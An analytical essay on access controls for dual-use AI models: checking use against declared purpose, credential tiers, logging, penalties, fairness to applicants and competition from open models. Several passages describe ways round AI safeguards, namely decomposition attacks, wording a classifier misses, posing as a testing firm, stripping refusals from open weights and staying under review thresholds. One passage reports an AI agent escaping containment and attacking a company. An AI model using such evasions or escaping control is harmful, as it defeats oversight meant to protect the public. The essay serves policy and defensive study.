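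## The case for comparing actual use with the declared purpose

A university or a government can vouch for what an applicant plans to do with a model, but only the provider can see what the applicant asks it after getting access. Feldman and colleagues want institutions to do the vouching, but they also want providers to keep comparing each user's activity with their declared purpose.

The argument for comparing use with the declared purpose is that applicants can lie about their project but still have to ask for the help they want. Someone who declares a study of bee genetics to get help with a toxin must eventually ask about the toxin. They can invent a harmless reason for each question, as the espionage group GTG-1002 did when it posed to Claude as a testing firm. But they have to maintain the story for as long as the work lasts, whereas an application only has to convince a reviewer once.

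On this view, an application is useful even if it proves very little, because it gives the provider a baseline to compare with actual use. If an unknown user asks about viral proteins, the provider can only guess whether the user has a reason to ask. If the user has declared a project, the provider can check whether the question belongs to it. Providers also need both identity checks and monitoring. Feldman and colleagues point out that an identity check alone can't detect gradual misuse, and that monitoring an anonymous account can't establish who was responsible.

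### From the declaration to a decision

A full comparison has seven steps:

1. The provider records the declared scope as separate facts, such as the organisms or computer systems involved, the tasks, the users and the end date.
2. It logs what each user asks and what the model produces.
3. Software sorts each exchange by subject and by how dangerous the help could be.
4. The software compares the result with the declared scope and flags anything that doesn't fit.
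5. It adds up the flags for each user, because one odd question means little.
6. When the total passes a threshold, a person reads the exchanges.
7. That person asks the user for an explanation, narrows the access or revokes it.

The first step largely determines how well the others work. If Calder Testing declares "penetration testing", almost any attack fits. If it declares a test of two named servers at the water company between March 3 and March 14, software can flag a third server or a test on March 20. Even then, the comparison can miss misuse because companies reuse the same ranges of private network addresses, so an address inside the water company's network can be identical to one inside a hospital's.

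For biology tools, Feldman and colleagues suggest two existing methods for the third step. A homology search looks for known sequences that resemble the one the model produced, and functional annotation estimates what the new sequence does. Both are imperfect. For example, a homology search can't detect a dangerous design that resembles nothing in the database.

Two researchers with different declared purposes might produce similar viral sequences. One has declared work on influenza vaccines. The software flags the sequences because they resemble parts of a pathogen, but a reviewer sees that vaccine work explains them, and the researcher carries on. The other has declared an analysis of mitochondrial genomes, the small sets of genes inside the structures that supply a cell with energy. That work gives no obvious reason to generate influenza proteins, so the case goes to a more senior or more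 thorough review. The provider can hold back the flagged output in the meantime.

A filter that looks only at outputs can't distinguish the two researchers in the example, since their outputs are nearly the same. Comparing use with the declared purpose is less useful against people who plan to deceive. Someone who wants viral sequences would probably declare vaccine research rather than mitochondrial research, so their use would match their declaration. The second researcher is more likely to be someone whose work has changed, a colleague borrowing the login or a thief with a stolen password.

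Comparing actual use with the declared purpose gives someone planning misuse a harder choice than the application alone does. To declare influenza vaccine work convincingly, they may need a laboratory, a funder and a colleague who will confirm the project. Declaring mitochondria research takes much less support, but the requests they care about will then stand out. A provider gets this benefit only if it asks for more evidence when the declared scope is more dangerous. If it approves both declarations after checking only a passport, they will declare the vaccine work because it covers more of what they want to ask.

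Feldman and colleagues model the last steps of their proposal on banks' efforts to detect money laundering. A bank's software flags unusual transfers, and staff then decide whether an ordinary explanation is enough. They would likewise require a person to make any decision to suspend or revoke access. They don't say how many flags should trigger a review, and accept that providers will have to find workable thresholds from experience.

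### Matching credentials to kinds of answers

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes that software instead check each answer against the user's verified credentials, so it wouldn't need to know the user's project.

Experts would first divide a field into categories by risk. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certification. When the model starts to produce an answer, the system identifies the answer's category and checks whether the user has the required credential. If not, the system can refuse and state which verification would unlock the answer. If the category is unclear, the system can generate the answer with extra logging and a further check before the user sees it.

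Wybitul's rule is meant to stop decomposition attacks, in which someone breaks a harmful request into questions that each look ordinary. A filter will probably block a request to explain how to help a virus avoid the immune system, but it may allow a series of textbook questions whose answers add up to part of the same explanation. Under the rule, the attacker would need a credential for the sensitive questions, however innocently they phrased them.

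Most of the system doesn't exist. Wybitul considers three ways to do the classification and says nobody has validated any of them for this purpose:

- A provider could train a separate model for each set of permissions. A user can't extract knowledge that a model never had, but the provider might have to maintain dozens of models.
- It could put each sensitive subject in its own module within one model, and check the user's credentials whenever that module switches on. An attacker who kept the module off would also lose the knowledge stored in it. Wybitul calls this method "entirely theoretical".
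- It could adapt the classifiers that providers already use. These exist, but they are often smaller than the model they monitor, for the sake of speed, and an attacker may find wording that the model understands and the classifier doesn't.

Defining the categories would also take a lot of work. Official lists tend to name whole organisms or chemicals, so experts would have to divide the research on each one into pieces of knowledge and decide how often each piece serves a harmful purpose. Some pieces may be essential to both a weapon and a vaccine, in which case no division will separate the two uses. A biosafety certificate that exists in one country may also have no equivalent in another.

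Wybitul estimates that even a crude version, which demanded verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries to a general model. That average doesn't reflect the burden on biologists, because it includes users who only ask for things like recipes and would never face the check. A virologist could face it all day, and the burden would depend on how long one verification lasts.

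Anthropic's cyber tiers partly implement the idea. The same model blocks different tasks depending on which tier the user is approved for, and Help Net Security reports that some actions, including deploying ransomware, are still subject to real-time blocks even under Red Team Access. But the tiers are much coarser than Wybitul's categories, so a firm that needs one offensive technique gets access to a range of them.

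Matching credentials to answers also leaves the purpose of the work unchecked. Kemp would hold the biosafety certificate in both versions of her story, so the system would give her the same answers whether or not she was honest. A provider could narrow her access by making both comparisons. Her certificate would make her eligible for answers about sensitive virology, and her declared project would limit those answers to influenza.

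### Logs and confidential work

Monitoring of this kind requires records. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its Cyber Verification Program, and by default people review the flags that its software raises. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support this human review, so only organizations exempt from data retention can use the program there.

TechRadar reports that Anthropic retains data from some of its models for 30 days. The company says this is because detecting an attack can require connecting activity across several sessions, users and accounts. Many corporate customers would prefer zero data retention, under which software checks each prompt and answer and then discards them. The provider can still block a single dangerous request, but it can't later read the requests that led up to it.

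Some honest applicants have good reasons to object. If Calder uses the model to test the water company, its logs could list weaknesses that the water company hasn't fixed yet, which would be very useful to an intruder who got into the provider's records. The contract may also forbid Calder to share that information. A vaccine laboratory might leave sequences it hasn't patented in the logs of a provider that does its own life-science research. Wybitul also warns that linking questions to verified names creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

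One of Anthropic's two responses is to let organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models use the cyber program without data retention, though only for work on their own systems. That would cover a bank's internal team but not Calder's work for clients. The exemption protects confidential work, but it also removes most of the history that a reviewer would need.

The other response is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September but had not made generally available by early December 2026. The Stack presents it as an answer to customers put off by the retention policy, and notes that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, software checks a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and of serious misuse, such as attempts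 to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. The logs can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that the alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them.

Whether this is adequate depends on who is lying. If Kemp is deceiving Harwick University, the alert goes to Harwick's security office, whose staff want to know and can visit her laboratory. If the founder of Calder is lying, the alert goes to her, and she can change her wording to avoid another. Customer-held logs therefore suit large organizations in which the people reading the alerts don't answer to the people using the model. They are a bad fit for a small firm that the provider has never dealt with. A provider could require an outside reviewer for such firms, much as companies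 hire outside auditors for their accounts.

The signals Anthropic lists would be worrying from almost any customer. A comparison with the declared purpose also has to catch ordinary work, such as a network test, when it falls outside what the user declared.

### When someone else uses the access

Logs can also show that the wrong person is using an account. One published case involves Claude Mythos, the model behind Project Glasswing. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that a handful of people in a private online group had used the model since the day Anthropic announced it, with help from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They had not used it for cyberattacks, and they still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic was investigating and had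 no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor's environment.

The contractor was a supplier to Anthropic, not a customer who had applied for access, but the lesson also applies to approved customers. A classifier that looks for attacks would have found little, because nobody was attacking anything. The provider would have had to notice that the people using the model were not the people it had approved, for example from unfamiliar devices or from work unrelated to the contractor's job. Anthropic's statement referred to a "report" of unauthorized access, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that somebody else noticed before the company's own monitoring did.

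User limits make it easier to compare actual use with the declared purpose. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people across the 40 or so selected companies probably had access to Mythos, which he thought made a leak almost inevitable. Anthropic now caps Red Team Access at 75 users and Specialized Access at 25, including every administrator of the organization's console. A reviewer can learn the habits of 25 people, but Defense Access has no default limit for organizations, so a stranger using it at a large company would be much harder to spot.

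### Penalties in the contract and in criminal law

A provider that finds a mismatch can also punish it. Under OpenAI's biology terms, the customer promises that its application is "true and correct in all respects", while the person who signs declares only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after proper inquiry. If Kemp deceives Harwick, the official who signs for the university has told the truth as far as they know it, but Harwick has still broken its promise because the application is false.

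Besides reporting changes to its answers, Harwick must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, unauthorized access or any other violation of the terms. OpenAI asks customers to confirm that they have a channel for reporting misconduct and a named person responsible for insider threats. These duties are useful because a colleague who overhears a strange conversation may have better evidence than the logs. But the 24 hours start when the customer becomes suspicious, which could be months after the misuse began.

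If Harwick breaks the terms, OpenAI can suspend or end its access without a refund, demand more documents or go to court. As in the cyber program, the customer must also cover what OpenAI owes to third parties. Government bodies that can't legally accept this duty are exempt, and these may include some public universities.

Feldman and colleagues propose a shared exclusion registry, which would make a ban a heavier penalty. They argue that it would also make providers more willing to impose one, since a company may hesitate to ban a paying customer who will take their business to a competitor.

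Criminal law reaches some false applicants, but less directly than the announcements about it might suggest. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing three federal statutes, along with other applicable laws, against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. The three statutes cover identity fraud, unauthorized access to computers, and wire fraud, which is fraud carried out through electronic communications. The order doesn't mention lying to an AI provider. Someone who gets Red Team Access with a false application and then breaks into a hospital's computers falls under the order because of the break-in.

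Lying on an application might still be a crime, depending on what the lie is about. According to a law firm's analysis published by Mondaq, the identity fraud statute covers names, passport numbers, fingerprints, voice prints and retina or iris images, and perhaps the credentials for an online account. An applicant who uses a stranger's passport as part of another crime could therefore face serious charges. If she shows her own passport but invents a client, she has not misused anyone's identity, and prosecutors would have to turn to wire fraud. That charge requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so they would have to argue that access to a model counts as property. The criminal law is therefore less clear about lies concerning the project than about lies concerning identity, which a document check might already catch.

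### How large the penalty has to be

Whether penalties deter lying depends on the chance of getting caught. Let *d* be the probability that the provider detects the lie, *G* what the applicant gains from a lie that succeeds, and *L* what they lose if it fails. Suppose that an applicant whose lie is detected gains nothing. Lying then pays on average when

(1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*.

Lying loses an applicant more than it gains them, on average, only if the penalty exceeds *G* multiplied by (1 − *d*)/*d*, where *G* is the gain from lying undetected and *d* is the chance of being caught. If the provider catches one liar in five, *d* is 0.2, and the penalty must be more than four times the gain.

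| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × the gain |
| 20% | 4 × the gain |
| 10% | 9 × the gain |
| 5% | 19 × the gain |
| 1% | 99 × the gain |

Suppose, for illustration, that Calder could earn $20,000 by serving a client without the extra approval, but would lose $200,000 in future work if it lost its access. The undeclared work would be unprofitable on average if the chance of detection exceeded about 9%. For an extortionist who bought his identity documents for $200 and expects to make $1,000 from the access, the chance of detection would have to exceed about 83%. He has no reputation to lose, and if the provider bans him he can buy another set of documents. Monitoring that deters Calder could therefore have little effect on the extortionist.

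The formula understates the penalty needed to deter lying, because it assumes that detection takes away the whole gain, and a user who has copied an answer keeps it. If a liar keeps the whole gain, lying is worthwhile whenever *G* is greater than *dL*, so at a detection rate of 20% the penalty has to exceed five times the gain. Applicants also act on the detection rate they expect, which may be much higher or lower than the real one. Nobody knows the real rate, because a provider can't count the liars it has missed.

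Harsh penalties can make up for weak monitoring only if reviewers catch liars much more often than they punish honest users by mistake. Suppose a provider catches 1% of liars and sets a penalty of 99 times what they stood to gain, so that lying breaks even on average. If it also wrongly punishes 1% of honest users, and they stand to gain the same amount, honest use only breaks even too. The risk of punishing honest users is a good reason to ask for an explanation before revoking access.

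Some applicants are effectively beyond the law's reach. A state-backed group whose members never leave their country has little to fear from a US prosecutor, and a shell company's promise to cover costs is worthless if it has no assets. A shared exclusion list blocks only the names on it, so these applicants can return under new ones. The provider can still limit what they gain by noticing early that their actual use doesn't match the declared purpose and closing the account before they finish the work. It can also make each replacement identity harder to obtain, for example by requiring a company registration that is at least a year old, as Anthropic does for small testing firms.

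The formula also works poorly for an applicant who doesn't care about money. Someone who wants to cause an outbreak may accept any penalty that comes afterward. The provider can't deter such a person, so it has to rely on preventing access.

### Slow misuse, scope drift and speed

Users who spread out their harmful requests can stay below the threshold for review. Suppose software wrongly flags 1% of requests, each user sends 500 requests a month, and ten flags in a month trigger a review. An honest user gets about five false flags a month and reaches ten in roughly 3% of months, if the errors are independent. A dishonest user who adds two harmful requests a month, both of which the software flags, reaches ten in only about 13% of months. Lowering the threshold would catch that user sooner but also send many more honest users to review.

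The provider could add up flags over a longer period or give more weight to serious ones. But if logs are kept for 30 days, a reviewer can't review all of a six-month project unless the provider has kept a summary of the earlier use. Feldman and colleagues rely on monitoring to catch insiders but accept that it will struggle with slow, careful misuse.

The dishonest Kemp doesn't need to be patient, because her university project and her private agreement call for the same predictions. Every request she makes is about influenza mutations, as she declared, and she can make them all from her own office during normal working hours. The harm begins when she emails the results to the company, which the provider's logs don't record. Comparing use with the declared purpose can reveal requests that don't fit the project, but not whether a user has passed the results of legitimate requests to someone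 who shouldn't have them.

Software that compares actual use with the declared purpose should do much better with scope drift. In the venom case from Anthropic's September report, the move from building an atlas to optimizing toxins would show up in the requests even if the researcher didn't think to report it. The reviewer could ask what the optimized toxins were for and then amend or restrict the declared scope. But if the researcher had declared only "peptide research", the software would have found no mismatch.

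Most departures from the declared purpose are probably innocent, because research often changes direction. If a provider treats every departure as a breach, users will declare as much as possible at the start, and such broad declarations will make the comparison useless. The provider would do better to let users add a new task in a few minutes and penalize only those who hide one. Where applicants can't edit their answers, as in Anthropic's cyber program, a baseline taken from the application would gradually go out of date.

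The last difficulty is that a model answers in seconds, while a reviewer may take a day. If the help is dangerous enough, the review comes too late even when the software flagged the exchange correctly. For such cases, Feldman and colleagues' option of freezing a flagged output is more useful than any later penalty, because the user can't copy an output they haven't received.

Freezing outputs is easier to justify in some fields than in others. A vaccine researcher planning next month's experiment can usually wait a day for a sequence, but a security team trying to get an intruder out of a hospital's network can't, and its questions about the malware may look very much like an attacker's.

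## The case for asking applicants for less

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, was under attack. An autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology had escaped containment and broken into the company's systems. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that leading US models declined to analyze data from the attack because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Zhipu. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and alter it without applying for access.

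Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote afterward that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" need more powerful models without restrictions. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, argued that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, replied that AI companies should control who gets which capabilities instead of removing the safeguards.

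The case supports Kothari's position at least as well as Delangue's. OpenAI hadn't turned Hugging Face down, and it admitted the company to its trusted access program the following week. Approval before the attack might have prevented the problem. But a small hospital in the same position couldn't expect OpenAI to notice it within a week, and probably wouldn't have thought to apply before it needed help.

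### Applicants without an established institution

Carter and Butchello, who propose checks on users of biological AI tools, warn that tests of legitimacy are often biased toward people at established, well-resourced institutions. This bias disadvantages people at newer, poorer or less conventional organizations, particularly in the Global South.

This can happen without any reviewer intending it. Suppose Dorothy Kemp at Harwick University and a virologist at a two-year-old institute in Kampala apply with the same influenza project. Kemp has a university email address, papers in journals the reviewer knows and a funder with a public database of grants. The virologist in Kampala uses a personal email address because her institute doesn't run a mail server. She has published in regional journals, and her grant comes from a ministry that doesn't put its records online. Both applications are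 true, but a reviewer in California can confirm Kemp's in ten minutes and may never be able to confirm the other.

Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for such applicants. One thought a person should judge the evidence because automated checks alone weren't enough. A person can phone the ministry in Kampala, while software that counts publications will find fewer for these applicants. But people trust names they recognize, so a human reviewer could make the bias worse. The reviewer would need a written list of acceptable substitutes, such as a letter from the ministry in place of a database entry. The list would also fit Carter and Butchello's demand for transparent, consistently applied criteria.

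Some programs exclude whole types of institution before anyone reviews an applicant's evidence. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programs that give researchers access to advanced AI or the computing power to use it. Five accepted only certain types of institution, and the other five had no such rule. Most of the ten provide credits or seats and have little to do with dual-use work, although Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is one of the ten.

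Carter and Butchello's main answer to the fairness problem is hosted access, in which the developer runs the model and people use it over the internet. A downloadable model is open to everyone in theory, but users need suitable computers and the skill to run it. With a hosted model, the virologist in Kampala needs only an internet connection and an account, so she benefits even if she has to prove who she is. Several interviewees cited Galaxy Hub, a shared platform for biological data analysis, as an example of how hosting widens access.

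However, somebody has to pay for the hosting. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia doubts that university laboratories, which develop many of the newest biological models, will take this on. University promotion committees reward scientists for releasing models openly, and few would give credit for running a controlled service that costs money every year.

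OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to host their models, but they charge for much of the access. Anthropic doesn't offer its cyber program on the free plan. One participant in the NTI project thought all legitimate users should have free or low-cost access. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment partly meets this goal for security teams in the United States and abroad, but it is for people who protect essential services, so it won't help a virologist.

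Independent researchers can also get Anthropic's lowest cyber tier, Defense Access. The tier covers malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real, so it suits people who do that work. But it is a poor fit for a freelance penetration tester, because its safeguards still stopped most of the simulated attacks in Anthropic's test, and an individual can't apply for the next tier, however good their evidence is.

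Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor outsiders, but an institution can be slow even with its own staff. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, reports that a provider awarded her a workspace with 25 seats at a US university she doesn't name. The university's policy required a review even of free AI tools, so she requested one and limited the planned use to public or unrestricted research information. The system created a ticket, but 18 days later she had no substantive response. This is one researcher's account of one request, and it doesn't show how long universities usually take. But an outsider asking the same office for sponsorship would have less claim on its time than a professor who had already received an award.

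### What applicants have to reveal

Researchers also object to what they must hand over. Some of these objections are easy to meet. For example, the decoy developer did not want to send identity documents before knowing whether the project was in scope.

Other privacy problems are harder to fix. According to This Week in Security's *Papers, please*, a group of academics made a similar complaint about laws that require websites to check visitors' ages. They warned that these checks can store people's identities alongside what they look at, where thieves or governments may get the records, and can shut out people who lack documents. Age checks affect nearly everyone, while access programs affect a small group of professionals, most of whom have a passport, so access programs probably shut out fewer people. Their records could be more sensitive, though, because a list of named scientists and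 the toxins they study would be useful to a government that wanted to recruit or threaten them.

One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees feared that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Carter and Butchello also note that researchers in other countries may have difficulty using a platform run by the US government. Government vetting would therefore make access harder for some of the people it was meant to help.

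A live selfie can be an obstacle for blind applicants. Biometric Update's *AI fraud crackdown risks locking blind users out of biometric identity systems* covers a study of US government services, based partly on 219 Reddit posts. The study found that stricter biometric checks increasingly lock out blind and low-vision people. No comparable study covers AI access programs, but a blind security researcher would also have to line up their face and a document with a camera. A provider could offer a video call with a trained agent instead.

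Providers could reduce the exposure by leaving identity checks to a separate company. That company would keep the passport and send the provider a confirmation and a reference number. It would release the applicant's name only if the provider found serious misuse. It would also have to tell the provider when a banned person applied again, because the provider couldn't recognize them from the reference number.

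This arrangement doesn't keep the project secret. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* told applicants that it might ask about their security capabilities and the work they wanted the model to support. The program didn't exempt them from data retention by default. A provider can't check a project without learning about it, and each additional answer about the work reveals more of an unpublished idea or a client's weaknesses. The privacy objection is therefore strongest against the project checks that are best at exposing false applications. For that reason alone, a provider should reserve these checks for its most dangerous tiers.

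### Permission to study

When OpenAI widened its cyber program in April 2026, its researcher Fouad Matin said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) also reports that only vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers would get the more permissive model at first. Matin was arguing for wide access, but a company that approves some applicants and refuses others is still picking winners and losers, at least for a while.

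The choice can affect what scientists study. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that researchers at poorer universities often depend on free versions of commercial systems, which the companies can restrict or withdraw at any time, and argues that such limits shape the questions they can pursue. Suppose Kemp's funder and university have approved her influenza work, but an AI company refuses her access. She can still do the research with other tools, but more slowly. If the company approves vaccine design and refuses studies of immune escape, some virologists will move to vaccine design, although no scientific body decided that they should.

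Scientists also need access to check each other's results. If Kemp publishes a finding that depends on a restricted model, a skeptical colleague needs the same model to repeat the work. Carter and Butchello say developers should accept peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. If a provider granted access only for new projects, published errors would be harder to find.

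A company has a more direct conflict of interest when the applicant wants to study the company's own model. A researcher might want to show that the model's safeguards fail, or that it gives more help with a pathogen than the company has admitted. If these tests require an approved account, the company decides whether its critic can run them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense institute RUSI, reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have or how much freedom it gives them to assess a model. It adds that there is no agreement on what counts as adequate access for independent evaluators.

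European Union law allows the EU's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models and to appoint independent experts to do it, so those experts don't have to apply to the company for access. This doesn't help academics who want to study questions of their own.

The concern about private power is also international. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a duopoly in which American companies and Chinese companies policed by their government provide most closed models. It considers alternatives, such as an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but concedes that the current political climate favors an arms race. For the next few years, then, a tester in Nairobi or Lyon who wants to use the strongest closed models will have to meet a foreign company's requirements.

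RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers and for vetting experts, and rejects neither. Its complaint is about accountability, specifically who designs the tiers, whether the criteria are public and what recourse a rejected applicant has. Anthropic publishes a fair amount about what evidence it wants but offers much less on recourse. Its guidance lets a refused applicant reapply, preferably with stronger evidence, but mentions neither an appeal nor a duty to give reasons.

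Reapplying helps someone who uploaded the wrong certificate, but not an applicant whose reviewer misread good evidence, because that applicant won't know what to change and the same company decides again. The written reasons and fresh review that Calder would need from a government would help this applicant too, and a provider could offer both without asking applicants for any less.

### Open models and other providers

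Some critics go further and argue that the checks are futile because anyone who fails them can use another model. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives argued similarly in June 2026, after the US government cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models. AP's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (2026) quotes their letter, in which they described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of the signatories regularly used other models, including open-source ones, and they wrote that Chinese models were "only months behind the best American models". They were objecting to a ban by nationality, which is a much cruder test than an application, but their point about alternatives also applies to application checks.

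Anthropic has since published a comparison that supports them on some tasks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August. In one benchmark, models try to build complete, working attacks on V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and limited it to selected firms, so on this benchmark an open model nearly matched a restricted one about four months later.

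The safeguards on GLM-5.3 are not much of an obstacle either. Anthropic's researchers altered the downloaded model to weaken its refusals, and the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 at Zhipu's prices.

The benchmark covers one component of one browser, so it doesn't show that open models are four months behind in general. Success there doesn't show that a model can run a long operation against a company's network, let alone design a virus. Anthropic's approved applicants also now get newer models, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. If those are much stronger, the gap is wider than the benchmark measured. RUSI notes that people often cite a lag of months, but that the data behind this are open to challenge. It also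 thinks closed models keep an advantage in the deepest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in warning people about open models.

Even a short lag can be useful. OpenAI presents Daybreak as a way to equip trusted defenders before attackers can use offensive AI at scale, and four months is long enough to find and fix flaws in a lot of software. Slow approval reduces this advantage, because a defender who waits a month for access loses a quarter of it.

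To judge whether a refusal achieves anything, a provider has to compare its model with the best alternative the applicant can get. Suppose an intruder needs five days to build an attack with the restricted model, six with an open one and thirty with no AI. Refusing the intruder delays the attack by one day, rather than the twenty-five it would if they had no other model. If the attack took twenty days with the open model, the refusal would delay it by fifteen. The delay also depends on whether another company would approve the same person for a model as good as the restricted one.

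| | Other providers check as carefully | A provider with an equally good model checks less |
|---|---|---|
| Open models are far behind | A refusal sets an attacker back a long way, and does the same to an honest applicant refused by mistake | The attacker goes to the other provider, and the refusal achieves little |
| Open models are nearly as good | The attacker downloads one, and the checks mostly affect people who can't or won't use it | The attacker has two ways around the checks |

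Attackers already compare providers, as the Zhipu researchers in Anthropic's September report did when Fable 5's safeguards hindered them. A company that tightens its checks alone may therefore lose customers and gain little security. This is an argument for similar standards across providers, but they would also spread any unfairness, since every provider would reject the virologist in Kampala for the same reason.

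The Zhipu case also shows that open models' lag behind restricted ones depends partly on the checks. If a lab can train its open model on a restricted model's answers, loose verification helps open models catch up, and critics can then cite the smaller lag as evidence that verification is useless.

The complaints that refusals are unfair and that they are futile also conflict with each other. A refused applicant loses little if an open model is nearly as good, and if it is far worse, refusal hurts attackers too. Olejnik's argument avoids the contradiction only if honest people find it harder to switch than attackers do. This is plausible for some honest users. A bank or a government agency may forbid its staff to use a Chinese model, a rule that wouldn't bind a criminal group, and a small clinic may have nobody who can run one.

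Other honest researchers switch models easily. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) describes security researchers leaving heavily restricted American models for open ones, some of them Chinese, and cites flexibility and the ability to run a model locally as attractions. Running a model locally also solves their privacy problem, since no provider sees the logs, but it means no provider can notice if one of them later turns to crime. When a reviewer is unsure about an applicant, approving a low tier and watching how they use it may be safer than a refusal that sends them to a model nobody monitors.

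### Figures that would settle the dispute

Providers could settle much of this argument with records that only they hold. The most useful would be refusal rates by country and by type of applicant, such as individuals, universities and small firms. A difference in these rates wouldn't by itself prove bias. If a provider refused 30% of applicants from Kenya and 10% from Germany, the Kenyan applications might include more fraud, or the provider might be unable to search Kenyan registers. The provider would need to compare applications backed by similar evidence and publish the reason for each group of refusals. It could also count how many refused applicants it later approved for the same project. A high number would suggest that many of the original refusals were mistakes or were due to missing paperwork.

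Those rates would leave out everyone who never submitted an application, including the virologist in Taiwan whose university has no institutional account and anyone who stopped when asked for a passport. Providers could count the people who abandon an application, and universities or professional societies could survey those who never start one.

To learn what refused applicants do next, a provider could ask them three months later whether they did the work and which model they used. Most honest applicants have little reason to lie about that, although they might hesitate to admit using a model their employer forbids. Attackers won't answer truthfully, so evidence about them has to come from investigations of actual attacks. The futility argument would be much stronger if investigators kept finding that refused applicants had used open models in their attacks, and much weaker if they found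 that refused attackers had given up or managed only cruder attacks.

Seven of the ten programs that Lavinda examined reported no measure of use or results, and she didn't count the number of awards as one. She recommends that programs track how many awards lead to any use, how long that takes and whether the use continues. An access program could publish the same figures for approved applicants. They would reveal some failures that a refusal rate misses, such as a university that gets access and then takes months to let its own scientists log in.

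## What tests and known cases show about catching false applications

A provider can count the false applications it rejects, but not the ones it approves without noticing. To find out how many get through, someone has to submit deliberately false applications. Investigators have done this to the agencies that license radioactive materials in the United States and to companies that make DNA to order. In both fields, a reviewer has to decide whether a stranger asking for something dangerous has a legitimate use for it.

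### Fictitious companies and radioactive materials

US companies need a license to own many radioactive materials, which they use in medical equipment and in gauges on construction sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues the licenses in some states, and state agencies issue them in the rest. A terrorist might want the same materials for a dirty bomb, which scatters them with ordinary explosives.

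The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, set up two companies that existed only on paper. In February 2007, it sent nearly identical license applications to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and to one state agency (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007, *Nuclear Security*). An NRC examiner phoned to ask for corrections, including a written promise that the equipment would return to the company's office between jobs. The company had no office, but the examiner accepted the promise, and the license arrived about four weeks after GAO applied. The state examiner also phoned, and said she would inspect the office and storage area before granting a license. GAO withdrew that application because the company had neither.

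Because the applications were nearly identical, the results probably differed because of the procedures. The state always visited new applicants. The NRC gave its examiners 12 screening criteria, which included searching for the company online and asking the state whether it was registered, but examiners could skip them if they weren't already suspicious. Asking about registration wouldn't have helped much, because GAO had actually incorporated both companies.

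The companies were three or four months old when they applied. Anthropic's one-year registration rule for smaller testing firms would have turned both away.

The NRC suspended its licensing program after GAO reported the results, and issued further screening criteria in June 2007. It later told examiners to stop assuming good faith and to visit every applicant they didn't already know.

GAO then tested the stricter rules. According to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, GAO submitted three applications in the first half of 2015, each from a different company. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that investigators rented a vacant space for each company and did nothing to make it look like a business, so a careful visitor should have refused all three.

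Two agencies found problems with the GAO investigators' applications. Officials at one asked detailed questions about the business, which the investigators had trouble answering, and requested documents they couldn't produce, such as a state business license. The day after the visit, the officials reported that they couldn't verify the safety officer's work history, which GAO had made up. The other agency wouldn't issue a license until the site looked like a working business and had a secure storage container. Its officials also noticed errors in the building drawings.

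At the remaining agency, an official accepted assurances that the company would build its facilities, hire staff and set up safety procedures after it had the license, and handed over the license at the end of the visit. This agency used a longer and more detailed application form than the other two, and its most recent performance review had been satisfactory in every area. One of the agencies that refused had recently been under closer NRC oversight because of problems with its licensing staff. In these cases, whether the official tested the answers mattered more than the length of the form, though three cases are too few to show that long forms are useless.

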